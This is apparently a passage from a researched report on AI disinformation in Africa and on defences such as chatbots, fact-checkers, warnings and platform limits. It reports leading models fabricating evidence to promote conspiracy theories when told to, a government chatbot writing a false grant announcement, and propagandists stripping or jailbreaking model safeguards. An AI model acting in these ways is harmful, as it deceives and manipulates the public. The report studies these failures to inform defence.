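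Radio is vulnerable to voice cloning because listeners know a station by its voices, a problem Ohamadike (2026) warns about in *Africa's dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation*. A station that broadcasts a cloned recording by mistake lends the fake its own credibility, even with people who have never been online. Checking recordings before they go on air protects every listener at once, so training producers may be a better investment than training audiences. This is an inference from how radio works, and no trial has compared the two.

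### Chatbots that correct beliefs

Conversation can also work as a defence. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, about as much as the chatbot that argued for it raised belief. Chatbots also seem able to reduce belief in conspiracy theories that are still developing. In one experiment in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a chatbot discussed participants' own theories about the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by 7.5 points compared with an unrelated conversation and by 6.5 points compared with reading a list of facts.

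A chatbot should be compared with the list of facts, which is cheaper and which anyone can forward. In health, chatbots have not always done better. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) reports an online trial in which parents discussed vaccination against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. According to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), the 1,297 parents were more willing to vaccinate after either a chatbot or standard written material, but 45 days later only the written material still had an effect. Neither raised reported vaccination. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), the senior author said that in this study the chatbot did not beat what health agencies already had.

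Perhaps conversation helps most when each person has their own reasons for a belief, as conspiracy theorists do, and less when most people share the same few worries, because a leaflet can address those well.

In the main African trial, social media users in Kenya and Nigeria told a Messenger chatbot what worried them about the COVID-19 vaccine and got an answer to that worry. This increased their intentions to get vaccinated, which was the outcome the trial measured (Rosenzweig and Offer-Westort, *Conversations with a concern-addressing chatbot increase COVID-19 vaccination intentions*). More than 22,000 people used the chatbot, according to allAfrica's *AI Chatbots Can Boost Public Health in Africa*, which draws on a review of such systems. The reviewers found no other chatbot in operation with a measurable effect on public health. The trial's chatbot worked only in English, which excludes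 many of the people with least access to a nurse or a news site.

Other African health chatbots are in use or under development, but researchers have mostly tested whether people like them. *Building a safe, accurate AI companion* (Morris, Maricich and colleagues, 2025) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that gives young South African women private advice on HIV and connects them to clinicians. *Breaking barriers* (Govathson, Chetty-Makkan and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether a similar South African app was usable and acceptable. Neither paper compares users' beliefs with those of a group that had no chatbot.

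The strongest evidence on behaviour comes from Argentina, where researchers randomly assigned 249,705 people and counted vaccinations in government records. *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina* reports that a WhatsApp chatbot raised COVID-19 vaccination by 1.6 percentage points, 1 point more than a one-way reminder did. The chatbot helped people find out where, when and how to get vaccinated. This suggests chatbots are useful where the clinic is far away and the obstacle is practical, but the trial provides little evidence on whether they can change the minds of people who believe a rumour.

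### Chatbots that check facts

People already ask chatbots to judge rumours without being paid to. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1.56 million English-language requests to Perplexity and Grok, the chatbot built into X, between February and September 2025. On 188 posts that professional fact-checkers had rated, Grok agreed with a checker 57.9% of the time, and the checkers agreed with each other 59.3%. Grok's verdict was therefore about as reliable as a second fact-checker's, though neither was very reliable on these posts.

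Older AI fact-checks did harm. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed Americans headlines with verdicts from ChatGPT. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reused the data, ChatGPT labelled 90% of the false headlines as false, but it also labelled 20% of the true ones as false and gave an unsure verdict on another 65%. At those rates, in a feed of 90 true headlines and 10 false ones, it would mark 27 as false, and 18 of those would be true. DeVerna told PsyPost (*ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines*) that this version of ChatGPT is now outdated. Current models should do much better on American news, and *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports that AI fact-checkers helped people with several types of headline.

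African topics are harder for AI models, which have less reliable material to draw on. *Inconsistent AI Chatbot Responses on African Politics Risk Eroding Trust* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that leading chatbots give inconsistent answers to politically sensitive questions. *Fighting fake news with AI* (Ismail, 2026) describes tools that Dubawa, a West African fact-checking organisation, has built for local media and the public. These tools may close some of the gap, but there appear to be no trials of their effect on users.

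RSA Facts, a South African government chatbot still in a pilot phase, is meant to fight fake news but can be made to produce it. Cedras (2026) reports in *Government's New Anti-Misinformation Chatbot Generates Misinformation* that the chatbot, when told the user worked in government, wrote a false press statement announcing that a monthly social grant would rise from R370 to R1,500, with the social security agency's real phone number. When asked for yes-or-no answers, it also said that the governing ANC was corrupt and that three rival parties were not. The chatbot's value depended on people trusting the government's name, and a single forwarded message could have damaged that trust.

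Even a good AI fact-checker may not teach people much. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* reports an experiment with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore in late 2024 and early 2025. A chatbot guided some participants through checking an image against its caption and source. This improved their discernment by about 0.10 standard deviations, more than links or a written explanation did. A week later, without the chatbot, the advantage was gone. The researchers describe a decline relative to the comparison group, but the estimated loss was only slightly larger than the original gain and not quite statistically significant, so the chatbot probably left people about where they would have been without it.

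The other study often cited for this worry, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), is smaller and followed 67 people for a month. They were 21% more accurate with the AI's help, but their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower at the end than at the start. All 67 used the AI, so fatigue or harder items in the last session could explain part of the fall. Dependence on a checker isn't necessarily bad, as long as the checker is available. Someone on a WhatsApp-only data bundle may well be able to use a chatbot inside WhatsApp but may not be able to reach one on the open web.

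### An illustration of population impact

A defence that works in a survey still has to reach people. The average effect on a population is roughly

impact = reach × take-up × effect × share retained

Suppose a fact-checking organisation sends the warning about AI persuasion over WhatsApp to protect people who will later talk to a persuasive chatbot. The 20% reach is an invented figure, set generously high. The take-up figures are the increases in listening in the South African trial, with and without paid quizzes. The example assumes that the warning halves persuasion and that 38% of this effect is retained, which is the share that remained after a month in the climate-text experiment.

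| | Reach | Take-up | Effect | Share retained | Persuasion prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp campaign, unpaid | 20% | 25% | 50% | 38% | 1.0% |
| WhatsApp campaign, paid quizzes | 20% | 36% | 50% | 38% | 1.4% |
| Warning inside every chat window | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The unpaid figure may be too high, because people without paid quizzes remembered much less of what they heard. If take-up depends on how much people remember instead of how much they listen to, the figure falls to about 0.4%. Payment would then more than triple the benefit, but at up to R20 a quiz, six monthly quizzes would cost up to $7 a person, or $7 million for a million subscribers. Repeating the message is far cheaper. If reminders preserved 88% of the effect, as in the Kenyan text-message trial, the unpaid campaign would prevent 2.2% of the persuasion, more than the paid campaign without reminders.

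None of these inputs comes from a trial of the warning in an African country. The true numbers could easily differ by a factor of three, but the gap between the first two rows and the last one is much bigger than that. When a warning appears at the moment of persuasion, its reach isn't reduced by people not paying attention or forgetting.

### Acting on supply

That gap is the main argument for acting on the supply of persuasion through the companies that run models and platforms. Model developers can do more than display warnings. Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. In an earlier experiment, telling GPT-4o to use accurate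 claims reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but barely affected its ability to debunk them. Developers can therefore build models that are much better at informing people than at misleading them, but most of these developers had not done so.

WhatsApp's forwarding limits are easier to get around with an AI model, because a propagandist can use it to write a new version of a message for every group, and each version starts with a forwarding count of zero. Limits on how many strangers a new account can contact would still work, because they apply to accounts rather than to individual messages. The rules on broadcast lists would also still work.

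Much AI persuasion will come through channels nobody can supervise. Propagandists can download a model, remove its safeguards and run it themselves, and a jailbroken GPT-4o was as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Meta can't label private WhatsApp messages, and people running a hostile campaign won't add warnings to their own chatbot. On these channels users are the main defence, even though training them has had small effects.

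Each argument is right about a different channel. Most people who talk politics with an AI will probably use a handful of popular chatbots, where one company's decision covers all of a chatbot's users and a campaign aimed at those users would be a very weak substitute. For voice notes in family groups, corrections and warnings over WhatsApp and radio are nearly the only defences available. Encouragingly for that second channel, participants who talked to a chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory became only slightly more willing to post in favour of the theory, while debunking cut that willingness by 24 percentage points. But those posts were imagined and public, and Kenyans and Nigerians in the Messenger experiment were more willing to pass on falsehoods in private.
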